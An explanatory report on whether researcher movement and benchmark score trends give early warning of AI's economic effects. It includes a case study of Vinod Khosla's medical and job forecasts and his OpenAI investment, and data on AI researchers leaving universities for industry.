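# Talent flows and benchmark progress as early signs of AI's economic effects

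## What the two signals are and why they might give early warning

Some investors and forecasters use two measurements, talent flow and benchmark progress, to judge when artificial intelligence (AI) will begin to measurably change revenue, employment, wages, prices or productivity. Talent flow is the movement of researchers and engineers into or out of a field, a firm or a country, as when a physicist leaves a university post for an AI company. Benchmark progress is the rise in AI systems' scores on standard tests. In a July 2026 interview, Terra's *Vinod Khosla* (2026), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla summarized the method as seeing where the best people are going, then looking at the rate of progress rather than the present level.

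### The terms

Both signals may be what economists call leading indicators, measurements that tend to change before the outcome one wants to predict. The Conference Board's *US LEI Chartbook* (2022) traces the approach to economists studying recessions and recoveries at the US National Bureau of Economic Research in the mid-1930s. The Conference Board, a business research group, now combines ten leading indicators into one index for the United States. According to its *Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025), the index changes direction about seven months before the economy does. This interval between a signal and the economic effect it is supposed to predict is called the lead time. For AI, it is more natural to measure lead time in years. Sometimes the index falls and only a slowdown follows, not a recession. This is a false alarm, a signal that is not followed by an economic effect of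 the predicted size within the predicted time.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and over time. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and the score is the share a system answers correctly. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from paid work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) class adoption rates, usage and GDP growth as lagging indicators. They propose measuring capability directly to judge AI's economic relevance before adoption becomes widespread.

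A benchmark score means little without a comparison. The human baseline is the score people get on the same benchmark, and it depends on who took the test and under what conditions. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgment of AI systems with that of human researchers, uses a demanding baseline. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two of them then attempted each task, with equal computing and time budgets, and only the best human attempt counted. If two experts score 50 and 70, the baseline is 70 when the best attempt counts and 60 when the scores are averaged. Human parity is the point at which a system's score equals the human baseline, so a system that scores 65 has passed parity if the baseline is the average, but not if it is the best attempt. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025),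 a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to state how many people took part and how their conditions differed from the AI's, details that many headlines about "human-level" performance leave out.

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the loss of separation into a number. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by its standard error, a measure of how large a gap chance alone could produce. With $R$ for the result, the saturation index is

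$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

which approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise. To keep sheer size from deciding the matter, they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100. If the best system on such a test gets 90% right and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.82, which they label high. With the fifth-best at 80% it would be about 0.02. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 came out high or very high. A cluster of equal scores far below the ceiling can also produce a high index, and that they call stagnation.

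Parity and saturation are different events, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, because systems can all pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another. Saturation matters to forecasters because developers may stop publishing scores on a saturated test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. It adds that developers may also drop a test because of cost or marketing.

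### From researchers to statistics

The reasoning behind both signals has six steps: researchers enter a field, research improves, benchmark scores rise, companies release products, firms adopt them, and statistics on output, employment or productivity move. Talent flow measures the first step and benchmark scores measure the third, so talent flow should give earlier warning. It should also be less reliable, because it is five links away from the statistics, while benchmark scores are three links away. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, an inflow of researchers would lead to an economic effect about a third of the time, and a rise in scores about half the time.

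Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), divide the chain similarly into invention (new methods), innovation (products), adoption, and diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and households after someone has shown that it works). They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a burst of progress in the early stages does not make the later ones move as fast.

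More researchers will produce more research progress only if the problem can be solved with more effort, and a thousand talented newcomers could spend a decade on a problem without solving it. The link between research progress and benchmark scores seems more reliable, but scores can rise for other reasons. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for developers pursuing high scores while their models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

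Benchmarks mostly do not resemble the work people do, as Wang and colleagues found in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in a US government classification and found a heavy tilt toward programming. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, cite the resulting figures, in which topics such as mathematics and coding account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. We may therefore learn a good deal about software from rapid progress on a coding test, but almost nothing about nursing. Benchmarks also favor tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones,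 which make up a good part of most jobs.

The most visible gap in the chain is between what AI can do and how much people use it. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and estimated how much time it would save on each task. For 79% of the tasks with a large predicted saving, actual use of Anthropic's Claude was low. Apart from things a chatbot cannot do at all, such as physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and proprietary software. The exact percentage deserves little weight because the savings are simulated and the usage data come from one company. But *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) used a different method to compare capability with adoption in nine occupations and also found capability ahead.

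Firms can adopt AI without any change showing up in economic statistics. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, says that "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". Where researchers have directly measured how AI use affects productivity, the gains are smaller than benchmark curves would suggest. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, associates each year of progress in the leading models with an 8% cut in the time a task takes. Some economists also expect measured productivity to lag at first while firms pay for reorganization, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

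### What researchers might know

Talent flow may give early warning because it reflects private knowledge and career risk. People inside a field see the failed experiments as well as the published ones, and they know which problems are becoming solvable. Entering a field takes years of training that may be of little use elsewhere, so people who do it have more reason than commentators to judge the field's prospects correctly.

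The best evidence that workers' moves carry information comes from ordinary companies. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, took the CVs of LinkedIn users and reconstructed monthly hiring and departures at about a thousand large US firms. For each firm they computed

$$\text{net outflow} = \frac{\text{departures} - \text{arrivals}}{\text{employees at the start of the month}}$$

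so a firm of 1,000 people that loses 30 and hires 10 has a net outflow of 2%. They then tested a trading rule: buy the shares of firms with low net outflow, and bet against those with high net outflow. The rule earned 0.42% a month, or about 5% a year, beyond what standard models of risk would predict. For recently listed companies, which investors find hard to judge, it earned about 1.1% a month. The moves of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns well, and those of other workers much less so. In a survey, the workers themselves said that their employer's prospects had weighed heavily in decisions to join or leave.

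This is good evidence that technical staff know things investors do not. It is less clear how far this applies to AI as a field, because the study ranks firms against each other, and across a whole field every firm may be hiring at once. Departures also predicted returns better than arrivals did, whereas the AI argument relies on arrivals. Agrawal and colleagues found that outflows preceded higher operating expenses and lower earnings, with no significant link to revenue. This is consistent with workers being able to see that a project is in trouble, but it gives no sign that they can foresee demand. By analogy, an AI researcher's move may indicate whether the research will work but not whether hospitals will buy the result. Pay makes the signal harder to interpret, since a researcher on a high salary benefits from the move even if the product never sells.

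### Reading a trend before the crossing

Benchmarks might give early warning because they can show how fast AI systems are improving. A system that makes absurd mistakes today may still be improving so fast that it will soon match people, and an observer who looks only at its mistakes will miss this.

Suppose a system gets 16% of the items on a test wrong, its error falls by 30% a year, and people get 5% wrong. After $t$ years the error is $16 \times 0.7^t$ percent. It stands at 11.2% after one year, 7.8% after two, 5.5% after three and 3.8% after four. Setting it equal to 5 and solving gives

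$$t = \frac{\ln(16/5)}{\ln(1/0.7)} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

At the start the system errs more than three times as often as a person, and parity is a little over three years off.

Now suppose that error in real use is double the error on the test. Then the starting point is 32%, and the crossing takes $\ln(32/5)/\ln(1/0.7)$, or about 5.2 years. On the day the system reaches parity on the test, it still makes twice as many errors as a person in practice. Such gaps do occur. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the medical-records company Epic, which did well in validation and far worse in hospitals. (People, too, may err more on a busy ward than in a quiet test room, which would shorten the wait again. The calculation holds them at 5%.)

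The answer is sensitive to inputs that forecasters seldom know well.

| Assumptions | Years to the crossing |
|---|---|
| Error 16%, falling 30% a year; people at 5% | 3.3 |
| The same, with error in real use double the test error | 5.2 |
| The first case, with error falling 20% a year | 5.2 |
| The first case, with people at 3% | 4.7 |
| The first case, with 4 of the 16 points never shrinking | 7.0 |

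The last row represents errors that persist, such as those on cases that rarely appear in the training data. If 5 or more points of error never shrink, the curves never cross, but the first year or two of data would look much the same either way.

None of these figures includes the time adoption takes. If buyers needed another six years to test the system, change their procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes, the 3.3 years would become more than nine and the 5.2 years more than eleven. Patwardhan and colleagues, who favor capability tests as early evidence, note that electricity, airplanes and computers often took years or decades to go from invention to use across the economy.

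Customers may start paying for a system well before it matches an expert if they can easily spot and fix its errors, or well after if one error can kill somebody. According to Epoch AI, interest in ChatGPT surged once a system could hold a reasonably coherent conversation about almost anything, which is a much lower bar than matching an expert.

### Three forecasts that often pass for one

"AI will transform radiology by 2030" could mean at least three things. A capability forecast is a claim that a system will be able to do a given task to a given standard by a given date, and a test can settle it. A sales forecast is a claim that somebody will offer the system and customers will pay for it, which depends as much on price, liability and compatibility with existing software as on accuracy. An impact forecast is a claim that employment or output will change, and settling it requires official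 statistics and some estimate of what would have happened without the system.

Any of these forecasts can come true without the next. For example, a program that writes up medical consultations could beat human typists on every test but find no buyers because hospitals will not let recordings leave the building. Or it could sell very well but leave employment unchanged because clinics use the time saved to see more patients. An investor needs only the sales forecast to come true, so a large return on an AI company is weak evidence for an impact forecast, even when the investor who earned the return also made the forecast.

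Someone who predicts AI's technical progress well may still predict its social effects badly. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him on much else, call its technical predictions eerily accurate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Its predictions about effects on society were mostly wrong, even in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. The wording of a question can also shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites survey medians of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

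### What a fair test needs

*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) tests a system for predicting currency crises. Before counting successes, it defines a crisis as a rise in an index of pressure on a currency to more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. An indicator gives a signal when it crosses a set threshold, and the signal counts as correct only if a crisis follows within 24 months. The system showed signs of weakness in the Asian economies months before the crisis of July 1997, but it also frequently missed crises and predicted others that never came.

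A test of the AI signals needs the same three choices: an event, a signal and a time window. The event might be a 10% fall in an occupation's employment relative to similar occupations, the signal might be AI matching a named human baseline, and the window might be ten years. Without a window, a prediction can't be proved wrong, because the effect could still come later. A strict threshold for the signal produces few false alarms but often gives a late warning. *Leading indicators of currency crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) sets its thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises.

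The test also has to include fields where the signals appeared and no large economic effect followed. Suppose 10 of 40 fields went on to have a large effect, and the signal appeared in 8 of those 10 and in 12 of the other 30. Seeing the signal should then raise the estimated chance of an effect from 25% (10 of 40) to 40% (8 of 20), a modest but useful increase. Someone who studied only the 10 successes would find that the signal came first in 80% of them, but would miss the 12 false alarms and so overestimate how reliable it is.

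Judging a forecaster also requires looking at all their predictions, including the forgotten ones. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and published forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a hint predict them often and are occasionally right.

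Edison noted that studies of crises usually include only countries that have had at least one, and expected the resulting bias to be small in a large and varied sample. A handful of AI cases is neither large nor varied. It should include expert systems, the rule-based programs that drew researchers and corporate money in the 1980s, as well as image recognition. But AI cases alone cannot show how often able people move into a field of any kind and nothing comes of it.

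## Vinod Khosla's forecasts about medicine and his investment in OpenAI

Vinod Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982, became a venture capitalist in 1986 and started his own firm, Khosla Ventures, in 2004. Since 2012 he has forecast that software will take over most of what doctors do. In 2018 he agreed to invest $50 million in OpenAI, four years before it released ChatGPT.

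In the July 2026 interview with Terra, Khosla explained what had persuaded him. While speaking at MIT and Stanford, he noticed that the best talent was going into AI and concluded that research would progress well. He then looked at curves of AI performance, which was still far below human level. People joked about an AI that had asked an 80-year-old man whether he was pregnant. Khosla thought such blunders were a distraction because he expected exponential improvement to bring AI to human level in a couple of years.

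Khosla's reasoning does not consider customers. He says only academics were interested in AI in 2018. His method links researchers to benchmark scores, and beyond that he assumes that a large enough gain in capability will find buyers.

### Juniper Networks

Khosla traces his trust in exponential growth curves to 1996, when telephone companies favored ATM (asynchronous transfer mode) for carrying data over public networks. In ATM, the network plans the path of every packet of data. The alternative was TCP/IP, the internet's looser protocol. In Masters of Scale's *Investing in the age of AI, part 1* (2025), he recalled that every phone company he asked, apart from one startup, told him it would never use TCP/IP in its public network. But he had watched the protocol spread since Sun adopted it in 1982, and he judged that its growth had passed the flat early part of the curve. He backed Juniper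 Networks, which built TCP/IP equipment for those same companies. The $3 million investment returned $7.5 billion.

The case for OpenAI was weaker than the case for Juniper in one important way. The curve Khosla followed in 1996 showed that people were already using the protocol, so he was extrapolating adoption, which comes just before the economic effect. In 2018 he had only a curve of research results. He also doesn't mention talent when he tells the Juniper story. The story is good evidence that growth data can be a better guide than the opinion of experts who are committed to a rival product, but it provides little evidence about whether research progress leads to sales.

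### What he forecast in 2012

Khosla tore a knee ligament skiing in December 2011 and showed the scan to three surgeons, who recommended three different things. While recovering he wrote *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* (2012). Later accounts of this essay give it a horizon of ten years or of twenty-five. The essay has neither, but it does have several others, some with question marks attached:

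- Software would offer a useful second opinion in three years, or perhaps seven.
- Software that amplifies a doctor's own understanding would take five or ten years.
- Within 10 to 15 years a patient could ask a descendant of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for an opinion far more accurate than the average physician's. This assumed continued investment, and that the American Medical Association (AMA) did not block it.
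- "Eventually" people would not need average doctors for 90 to 99% of their care, though the best 10 or 20% would have to help improve the software for at least two decades.

The 80% figure came later that year. Davis Liu, a primary care doctor who heard Khosla speak in August, titled a blog post with the claim that technology would replace 80% of "docs". In December, Khosla wrote in *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do* that computers would eventually replace 80% of what doctors do. These claims are very different, since hospitals could keep every doctor and give each patient more time even if computers did most of the current work. But the claim about replacing doctors persisted, and Lev-Ram (2013) repeated it in *Vinod Khosla bets big on big data*.

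The ten-year version appears on Boys Who Cried AI, a website of failed predictions, with a quotation that it attributes to the January essay. The essay contains no such sentence. The twenty-five-year version comes from Khosla himself, who told Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*, that the 2012 essays had been his "25-year forecast". According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who used to argue with Khosla at conferences, remembers the forecast as 85% of doctors' work by 2035. It seems fairest to hold Khosla to the dates he printed in 2012, which means January 2027 at the latest for the opinion that beats an average physician's, and no date for replacement.

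His companion essay, *Will We Need Teachers or Algorithms?* (2012), is even vaguer. In it, Khosla asks whether education could do without teachers in their traditional roles "within a decade or two or three", and adds that technologists always get the timing wrong.

Khosla doesn't mention researchers moving into AI in either essay. He argued mainly from cheap sensors, the growth of medical data and the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He wrote that, with enough data, 90% of medical diagnosis would be easier than *Jeopardy!* This argument from a benchmark is weak because a patient's complaint, unlike a quiz clue, may not have a known answer.

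### Diagnosis and doctors by 2026

Second opinions from AI came later than Khosla forecast. The public got a program that would discuss almost any symptom in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly four years after the later of his two dates.

Khosla's forecast that AI would give better opinions than the average physician has proved more accurate. Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the first notes on 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* (2026) reports that the model reached the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. The gap between the model and the better doctor is about nine patients, and two doctors are a small sample for comparison. Khosla prefers a study of complex diseases by Arnie Milstein of Stanford. According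 to Khosla, doctors in that study were right 73% of the time, the AI 88%, and doctors using the AI only 76%, because they overruled it when it was right.

But Khosla had forecast that patients would be able to get this opinion by asking for it. A February 2026 article in *Nature*, which TecnoAndroid also describes, found that most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the information the models contain. Khosla warned in the Terra interview that an OpenAI model used without extra safeguards gets more than 30% of triage decisions wrong. He added that Curai, his son Neal's company, had cut that rate to zero. So the forecast has come true for written cases, roughly on time, but not yet for patients using AI on their phones without help.

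Emanuel has since changed his mind. In August 2026 he and the two Khoslas argued in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal, that by 2030 AI working alone would probably outperform doctors who use AI at five core tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that many of the studies they relied on were simulations and that some did not support the thesis. Emanuel and the Khoslas also have money at stake, and Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) lists the interests they declared, including Khosla's investments and Curai. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* (2026), replied that most *JAMA* essays have conflicts of this kind and that the central claim is plausible anyway. Emanuel's change of mind lends the claim some support because he had called the idea nonsense for years, but the claim is still an opinion about what will happen by 2030.

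There is no sign of the economic effect. Khosla's essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) puts the number of US doctors at about a million. If 80% of them had gone, 200,000 would be left. Yet Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid about 590,000 doctors in 2023, according to a study by Dan Zeltzer and colleagues that Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) describes. These counts rule out a collapse but are too rough to rule out a small effect.

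Zeltzer's team also calculated that procedures requiring a doctor's hands account for 68% of Medicare income in dermatology, 53% in orthopedic surgery and 45% in ophthalmology. Software without a robot could therefore do at most 32% of the work Medicare pays dermatologists for, well short of 80%. The figure could be much higher in family medicine, where 87% of the payments are for assessing patients and managing their care, though the researchers are uncertain about the future of that work.

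Khosla blames the slow uptake on incentives. A doctor who charges by the visit loses a fee whenever AI replaces a visit, so he advises startups to sell to health systems that receive a fixed sum per patient. This explanation is partly hindsight, but he had already named the AMA's opposition as a risk in 2012.

### The OpenAI investment

On September 13, 2017, Khosla gave the lunchtime talk at the National Bureau of Economic Research's Toronto conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In 2026, he recalled showing economists there the curves of progress and telling them that AI was a couple of years from human performance. In an interview at about the time of the talk, Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017), he described a different message, that education might no longer protect workers from machines, and said he expected medicine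 to take 20 years to transform, "give or take 10". He may have said all of these things, since matching people on a test is different from transforming medicine, but the shorter forecast comes from his memory nine years later.

The following year OpenAI, then a nonprofit, needed money. Khosla said in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026) that Elon Musk had gone back on a promise of $1 billion. Khosla agreed to invest $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, and his firm paid in 2019. The investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. He did not ask his fund's backers for permission, but he wrote to them to apologize, admitting that OpenAI had no product, business or revenue plan.

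Khosla has given at least four reasons for investing in OpenAI. He told Albergotti in 2023 that the best talent from every university was going into AI. He stressed the curve to Masters of Scale and likened it to TCP/IP. He told Fortune that Google and the Chinese company Baidu both had strong AI and that the West needed another effort. Finally, he could lose only what he put in, while the possible gain was enormous, so he told Albergotti that "the probability of success almost doesn't matter". He did not know whether the breakthroughs would take three years or ten.

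If ChatGPT is the breakthrough, it took about four years, which is within Khosla's range of three to ten years, although a range that wide is easy to hit. By April 2026 OpenAI's for-profit arm was worth nearly $1 trillion, according to Fortune (April 2026). Khosla had paid $50 million for a stake that Fortune (2023) puts at about 5%. If later funding rounds had not diluted it, that stake would now be worth nearly $50 billion, almost 1,000 times what he paid. His real gain must be smaller, and much of it may exist only on paper. The Next Web's *Thrive Capital's first investor letter*, about another large shareholder in OpenAI, notes that a valuation becomes money only when someone pays it.

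This is an excellent result for a sales forecast, but not evidence for an impact forecast.

### Eighty percent of jobs by 2030

Khosla's forecast about work in general has moved a great deal. In March 2023 he told Albergotti that AI would be capable of doing 80% of all jobs in 25 years, so by 2048. His 2024 essay kept the 25 years but changed the claim to 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. Then in July 2025 he said that AI would be able to do 80% of any economically valuable job within five years, in words that American Kahani's *Venture Capitalist Vinod Khosla Forecasts Massive AI-Driven Job Displacement and Corporate Upheaval* (2025) preserves. The date had come forward by 19 years in ten months. (The headline on Lutz (2025), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*, turned this into AI replacing the jobs, the same slip that reporters had made with doctors.)

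In March 2026, Khosla told Fortune that by about 2030 AI would be able to do "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs". The two figures do not match, but they make sense if he was thinking of his 2024 forecast, because 80% of 80% is 64%, or about two-thirds.

A forecaster should change a date when the evidence changes, and AI improved quickly in those years. But Khosla now has claims on record for both 2030 and 2049, so almost any outcome in between will agree with something he said. His most testable economic forecast is narrower. Financial Express' *IT and BPO services will disappear in next 5 years* (2026) reports that he said in early 2026 that India's IT services and outsourcing industry would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years". The industry's revenue and payrolls will show by 2031 whether he was right.

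| Forecast | Capability | Date | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996: public networks will use TCP/IP | Right | None given | Juniper returned 2,500 times the investment |
| 2012: software gives second opinions in 3 to 7 years | Right | Nearly 4 years late | None forecast |
| 2012: patients get opinions far better than the average doctor's in 10 to 15 years | Right on some written cases, unproven for patients alone | Window closes January 2027 | None forecast |
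| 2012: computers eventually replace 80% of what doctors do | Not reached | None given | No collapse in the number of doctors |
| 2012: no teachers in traditional roles in one to three decades | Open | 2022 to 2042 | Open |
| 2017, as he recalled it in 2026: human performance in a couple of years | Reached later, on some tests | Too early | None forecast |
| 2018: breakthroughs in 3 to 10 years | Right | About 4 years | Very large gain in OpenAI's value |
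| 2025 and 2026: AI able to do 80% of jobs | Open | About 2030 | Open |
| 2026: Indian outsourcing disappears | Open | 2031 | Open |

Khosla might object to the whole table. He told Xconomy in 2017 that nobody can make predictions when innovation is involved, so he calls everything he writes speculation. In his undated slides on medicine, *2030: 20% doctor included?*, he writes that he will be wrong on the specifics but "directionally right".

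That is a reasonable way to explore what might happen, but Khosla does not keep to it. In his first 2012 essay, he called a world mostly without average doctors more likely than not, which is a statement of probability. When the investor Marc Andreessen said in 2016 that Khosla expected doctors to go away, Khosla angrily denied it, according to Fortune (2016), although Andreessen's summary was close to what Khosla had written. "Almost certainly within the next five years" is also a prediction by any ordinary standard. No result could prove his looser claims wrong. On one slide, for example, he speculates that within ten years data science will do more for medicine than all the biological sciences combined, but he does not explain how anyone would measure this.

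### Clean energy and the problem of remembered successes

Khosla has also made large investments that failed. Between about 2005 and 2012 he invested heavily in clean energy, including the biofuel company KiOR, which went bankrupt in 2014. MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014) mentions high-profile clean-energy bets among his failed investments and describes him as unapologetic. He told the magazine that he did not mind failing, as long as his successes were consequential.

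Whether these losses count as a false alarm depends on why he made the investments. If he saw able researchers moving into biofuels and yields climbing toward those of oil refining, then both signals were present and the economic effect never came. If he was betting on oil prices or climate policy, the losses are not evidence for or against the method. But that would mean he sometimes invests for other reasons, so his successes are not automatically evidence for the method either. For example, in 2018, the same year as the OpenAI commitment, he invested in nuclear fusion against the advice of the US Department of Energy. In the Terra interview, he defended that investment by pointing to what determined founders can achieve and did not mention talent flows or curves.

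OpenAI's success can't settle the matter, because venture capital pays so well for being right once. If a bet returns $M$ times the money when it works and nothing when it fails, it breaks even on average when the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{M}$$

An investment that would return 1,000 times its cost if it succeeded needs only one chance in a thousand of success to break even on average. An investor could be wrong about 99% of such companies and still become very rich. In his December 2012 essay, Khosla expected perhaps 90% of innovators in medicine to fail and most investments in them to lose money, with a few successes more than making up for the losses.

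A poor method for picking companies might find a giant winner once in 100 tries, and a good method five times in 100. Khosla had made more than 100 investments by 2013, according to Lev-Ram. Over 100 independent tries, the poor method has a 63% chance of finding at least one giant winner, and the good method has a 99% chance. Someone who initially thinks an investor is equally likely to be using either method, and then learns only that the investor had at least one giant winner, should put the probability of the good method at about 61%. With at least two, counting Juniper, the probability rises to 78%. This is evidence that Khosla is skilled at picking companies, but he cites talent in only one of the two cases.

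Khosla gave these accounts of the talent signal in 2023 and 2026, after OpenAI had succeeded. He had several reasons in 2018, and people naturally remember best the ones that events confirmed. He told Lev-Ram in 2013 that he had never calculated a return on investment or used data tools to judge an investment's likely outcome. Khosla Ventures now advertises "over $1T of value creation" on its home page, beside a selection of successful companies that begins with OpenAI.

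Khosla's slides on medicine mark nine companies as Khosla Ventures investments, including AliveCor, which turned a phone into a heart monitor, and Adamant, which hoped to detect lung cancer from a person's breath. He chose all nine before anyone knew how they would do, so their combined record would be a better test of his judgment about AI in medicine than his investment in OpenAI.

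## The move of AI researchers from universities to companies

Khosla judged where talent was going by what he saw when he spoke at MIT and Stanford. Economists have since measured one part of that flow, the move of AI researchers from universities to companies. In the United States, the share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

These figures come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), who linked academic papers to the job and earnings records that US employers file for unemployment insurance. Papers give an author's name and institution but no personal identifier, so they looked for people of the same name who lived within 50 miles of the institution and had a job there within two years of publication. They counted people as AI researchers if the field they published in most was AI or a neighboring topic.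 The resulting job histories cover 42,000 people and end in 2021. Earlier studies relied on papers alone and lost track of many researchers who joined companies and stopped publishing.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| University AI researchers under 40 leaving for industry each year | 4.4% (2010) | 6.6% (2021) |
| 99th percentile of pay in industry, in 2015 dollars | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
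| 99th percentile of pay in universities, in 2015 dollars | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |

The researchers who left were disproportionately young, and about 70% of them stayed in industry over the next five years. In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) used publication data and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Once in industry, AI researchers earned 63% more than similar researchers who had moved from one university to another, compared with a 23% difference for scientists in general. The AI researchers in industry also published about two-thirds fewer papers and filed about six times as many patents.

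The change is just as clear among new graduates. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences to their online CVs. Three years after their PhDs, 5% of the 2005 graduates worked at one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) and 26% held tenure-track university posts. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%. Graduates of the top 50 departments shifted at least as much as the rest, so the companies were not just hiring people universities did not want.

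### When the move sped up

Akcigit and colleagues see two turning points. The first came in the early 2010s, when top pay in industry began to climb steeply. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet, and Google bought their startup and hired all three the next year. The second came in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After that year, the share of young university researchers leaving for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year.

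The second turning point is less certain than the first. Akcigit and colleagues count a firm as long-established once it has at least 1,000 employees and is at least 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so part of the jump may come from Google being reclassified. But moves to all other firms held steady at 2.6%, so more young researchers were leaving overall.

In 2012, benchmark scores rose before researchers rushed into companies. The move to industry was therefore not an early warning of deep learning's technical success, though it may have been one of its commercial success. OpenAI released ChatGPT about ten years after AlexNet and five years after the second turning point.

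This lead time depends on what counts as AI revenue. Companies such as Google could use deep learning to improve search and advertising long before anyone paid for a chatbot, but they do not report that income separately. If that income counts, the lead time may have been only a year or two.

The starting date is also uncertain. The share of AI researchers in industry rose steadily from 2001, so anyone who treated any increase as a signal would have seen one a decade before AlexNet.

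### Why researchers move

Researchers may join companies because they foresee commercial success or because companies make them better offers. Miserocchi and colleagues studied the offers using data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' reports on both rejected and accepted papers. They followed about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 to see whether acceptance changed where they worked.

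Accepted authors had better papers on average and stronger careers already, so a plain comparison would mislead. Nor could they compare papers just above and just below a cutoff score, because the editors do not apply one. Instead they estimated each author's chance of acceptance, $p$, from referee scores, education, earlier jobs and other characteristics, and gave each rejected author the weight

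$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Miserocchi and colleagues weighted the rejected authors so that they matched the accepted ones on average. A rejected author with a 75% chance of acceptance has a weight of 3, and one with a 20% chance has a weight of 0.25. They left out authors who already worked at one of the six large companies. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of these companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Acceptance moved male students toward the large companies and female students toward tenure-track posts.

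This is fairly good evidence of causation, although editors may have seen merits in a paper that the referees' scores missed. Researchers learn little about whether AI will make money from getting a paper into a conference, but companies become more likely to approach them. So at least part of the flow reflects companies' demand for researchers, not what researchers privately know. Companies may also have good private knowledge, but in that case an investor watching the flow would be learning what employers know.

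### What happened at firms that hired AI staff

The best evidence that AI hiring comes before economic results is from US listed companies. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used 180 million job advertisements and the CVs of 535 million people in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They used the advertisements to find which skills employers ask for alongside machine learning, computer vision and language processing, then searched the CVs for people with those skills. They compared each firm's growth between 2010 and 2018 with the change in the AI share of its workforce over the same years.

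A firm whose AI share rose by one standard deviation more than another's grew by an additional 19.5% in sales, 18.1% in employment and 22.3% in market value. For sales, that is about 2.2% extra a year. The extra growth began two to three years after the hiring, and the firms that hired had not been growing faster beforehand.

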